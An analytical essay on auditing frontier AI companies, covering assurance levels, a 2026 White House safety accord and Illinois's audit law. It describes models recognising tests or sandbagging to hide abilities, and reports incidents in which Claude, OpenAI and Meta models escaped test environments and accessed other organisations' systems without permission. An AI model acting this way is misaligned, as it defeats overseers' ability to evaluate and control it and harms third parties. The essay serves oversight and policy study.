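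Counting the worst harms is a poor way to measure a model's safety because they are so rare. A model with a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A model that was ten times safer would have a 99% chance, so ten years without a disaster would barely help anyone tell the two apart. Testers therefore measure abilities that could lead to a disaster, such as hacking. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring even those. The science journalist Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

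A model may also recognise a test. Suppose it breaks the rules in 2% of tasks that it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%. A model could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do.

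### Checking the safeguards instead

An auditor who can't measure the chance of a disaster can still check whether the developer's safeguards exist, whether they work, and whether anyone repairs them when they fail. Suppose a developer says that models under test can't reach the internet and that software alerts staff to any attempt. The auditor can read the network settings to confirm that the block exists, then test it by trying to contact an outside computer from inside the test environment.

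The auditor could make 50 attempts by different methods and count the alerts. If staff receive 47, the software has caught 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 98%. The auditor could then repeat whatever caused each of the last ten failures in the developer's records.

This approach works even if no disaster ever happens, because the auditor can trigger the safeguard at will. But the result covers only the kinds of attempt the auditor thought of, and a capable model may use others.

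### Four levels of assurance

An audit of an AI company could involve anything from three weeks of asking a chatbot questions to three years with access to every computer. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the developer's documents | Any difference between the documents and what staff do; abilities that are hard to draw out; hidden systems |
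| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the models' internals, samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large training runs that the developer didn't disclose | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
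| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could show convincingly that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a company that advertises its level without the auditor's findings reveals little about its safety.

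In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

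The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. These are small sums for a leading AI company. Finding enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the company is probably harder than covering the cost. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, as in the reformed factory audits in Gujarat.

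Some contributors to the paper work for organisations, including METR and AIUC, that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. But the paper openly describes what the cheaper audits would miss. At AAL-1, for example, auditors mostly have to take the company's word for how it works.

Each level also needs a way to stay up to date. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts. A finding that depended on a filter would lapse automatically if the company removed the filter.

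### Models that got out of their tests

Three of the companies that signed the White House accord had recently disclosed failures of this kind of safeguard. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

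These incidents happened during testing, so approval before sale, as in Tutt's proposal, could have come too late. For such models, someone has to check the laboratory before the developer starts testing.

The failures may have been partly organizational. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone at OpenAI foresaw trouble but lacked the authority to make the company act.

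### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and on 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives these deadlines.

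| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking | Give a team the power to check the controls and make sure that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
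| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator check the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board oversight | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer addresses the recent incidents directly. The accord's text, as given in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), requires companies to prevent their models from hacking, or from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". The controls apply during training as well as after release. But the accord sets no performance standard, so one company could set its own minimum at monitoring that catches 60% of escape attempts while another requires 99%.

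The internal team has the best chance of finding an open network connection quickly, because its members can test every environment every week. But it is a first-party check, and its members' careers depend on the company. If executives can overrule the team in private, the company could still repeat what reportedly happened at OpenAI.

An outside auditor can ask questions that employees have stopped asking. The accord rightly has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but it doesn't specify how much the auditor may see, so either of two arrangements METR has worked under could satisfy it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was limited to seven agreed questions. By contrast, Anthropic announced two weeks after signing the accord that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments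 (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

The board committee is unlikely to find a technical fault, but it could make executives fix one. To do so, it needs the internal team and the auditor to report to the directors without going through the executives. The accord has the committee "receive reports" from both but doesn't require anyone to disclose their contents to the public, so an outsider might not learn that a board had ignored a warning until something went wrong.

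The deadlines also come in an awkward order, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due. An auditor that arrives in December might help write the standards and then spend 2027 assessing its own advice. A company could avoid this by having its internal team write the standards and showing the auditor only the final version.

Since the signing, the White House has also set up a task force on AI. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that breaks the accord may therefore anger the president, but it faces no fine.

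### The Illinois law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, includes fines. Audits are the main difference between it and similar earlier laws in California and New York, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate AI auditors without making developers hire one, whereas Illinois will require the largest developers to have an audit every year. The details below come from an earlier text, the engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the signed act may differ on some points.

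#### Who needs an audit

The audits apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A computer doing a trillion calculations a second would need about three million years to reach that number. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue would be exempt from the audits, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

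The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in 1,000 separate conversations, however many people died. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine such harms too.

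#### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The signed law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines this as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. In the engrossed bill, the framework describes how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its staff use. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls in detail.

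The developer sets its own danger thresholds. Suppose a company's framework requires added safeguards once a model solves 80% of a set of hacking problems. If the model solves 78% and the company releases it without them, the auditor could correctly report full compliance, even if a model that solves 40% would already be dangerous. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, although the public can at least read the framework's threshold and object to it.

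A compliance audit can still find important failures. If the framework requires two senior staff to approve every test of a model's hacking skills, the auditor can check 30 tests and discover that nobody approved six of them. The bill also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its safeguards risks both a bad audit and a penalty.

The auditor's right of access is stronger than anything in the accord. Developers must provide all materials that the auditor reasonably needs, including full versions of documents they have published in redacted form, but they may require auditors to work on the developer's premises or take no notes. If METR had been carrying out this audit and had needed to ask more than seven questions, developers could not easily have limited it to seven.

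The rules on independence are less extensive. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't require it to change auditors or to wait before hiring the auditor's staff.

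#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with any secrets blacked out, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. This is a clear improvement on AB 1405, under which the auditor reports only to its client. The state can ask to see the report, but the developer may still black out passages, so officials could have trouble judging whether the secrets removed would also embarrass the company. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations, the audit provisions don't require the developer to respond.

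Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. That amount would matter little to the largest developers, though they might care about the publicity.

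Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time to build the necessary expertise, giving roughly a year and a half after legislators passed the bill. That is a sensible reason for a delay, since a rushed requirement would mostly benefit firms that already sell audits of paperwork. However, the delay also means that several generations of models could be released and replaced before the first audit report.

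### Which checks might have caught the escapes

Suppose the weakness behind an escape was an internet connection that staff had left open in a test environment. The available checks would have had very different chances of finding it:

| Check | What it would probably have found beforehand |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | That the model was good at hacking, but not that it had a way out |
| AAL-2 audit | The open connection, if the auditors sampled that environment |
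| AAL-3 audit | The connection, or the model's first use of it |
| Accord: internal team | The connection, if the team tried to get out of the environment itself |
| Accord: outside auditor | Anything from a written policy to the connection, depending on the contract |
| Accord: board committee | An earlier warning that executives had ignored |
| Illinois audit | That the company had a policy on test environments and whether staff followed it; the connection only if the auditor tested the controls |

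Sampling can easily miss a rare fault. If a company has 200 test environments and four have an open connection to the outside, an auditor who inspects 20 at random has only a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. Inspecting 100 raises the chance to 94%. A program that tried to contact an outside computer from all 200 every night would find all four, as long as it tried the right kind of connection. For this fault, a simple technical safeguard works better than an expensive audit, and the auditor helps most by checking that the program runs and that someone reads the results.

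An auditor could also have learned from the first escape. After one model escapes, the company should look for the same fault everywhere else, and an auditor can check that it did. At AAL-2 the auditor sees records of past incidents. Under the Illinois bill, the company's framework has to describe how it responds to *critical safety incidents*, but these include only injuries or deaths from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on the catastrophic scale, and deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not count.

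That is a serious gap, because minor escapes are the best available warning of major ones. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from aviation, where near-misses often come before crashes. Illinois could require companies to report confidentially any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not it caused damage. Companies would have to file more reports, some about trivial events, but the regulator would have incidents to count even if no disaster ever occurred.

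### First step or self-policing?

Supporters of the accord see it as progress for an industry that has mostly assessed itself. Basu quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more cautiously called it "a start". The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the measures into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

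A voluntary scheme can start quickly. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois's audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. Audits under the accord could also show which methods work before legislators write them into a statute. But the companies can drop their promises when keeping them becomes expensive, and the accord doesn't cover developers that never signed it.

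Critics focus on the auditors. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise but face very different scrutiny. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that proper rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers come from firms that sell audits, but METR's two very different assignments suggest that Desai is right.

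Eleven days before the accord, researchers proposed more specific rules in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. Evaluators would have full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. AI companies could not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Each company would host several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

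The condition on other business would exclude a consultancy that earns large sums from installing the audited developer's models for clients. The Illinois bill forbids a "financial interest" between auditor and developer, which may or may not cover such work. Developers could write the letter's conditions into their contracts without waiting for a court to decide whether it does.

None of these rules would settle how much danger is acceptable. An independent auditor with full access can report that a safeguard stops 94% of escape attempts, but under both the accord and the Illinois law, the developer decides whether that is enough. This may be tolerable while experts disagree about how to measure the dangers. But it would be a poor permanent arrangement, because the developer profits from the release and other people bear most of the risk.

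A national standard could change this, but the Institute for Security and Technology found the same problem in a proposed federal framework it reviewed in June 2026. The proposal's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term "severe risk", which it didn't define. CAISI, a government centre, would develop the measurement methods later with the companies under evaluation. CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but the public will gain little if the companies also help set the pass mark.

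Agreeing on definitions can take a long time. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by allowing developers to follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules include audits at least as strict.

Meanwhile, the companies could make their promises easier to judge by publishing their auditors' contracts, with secrets removed. By the end of January 2027, outsiders would know who the auditors are, which systems they may examine, whether they may test the controls themselves, and whether the company can stop them from publishing what they find.
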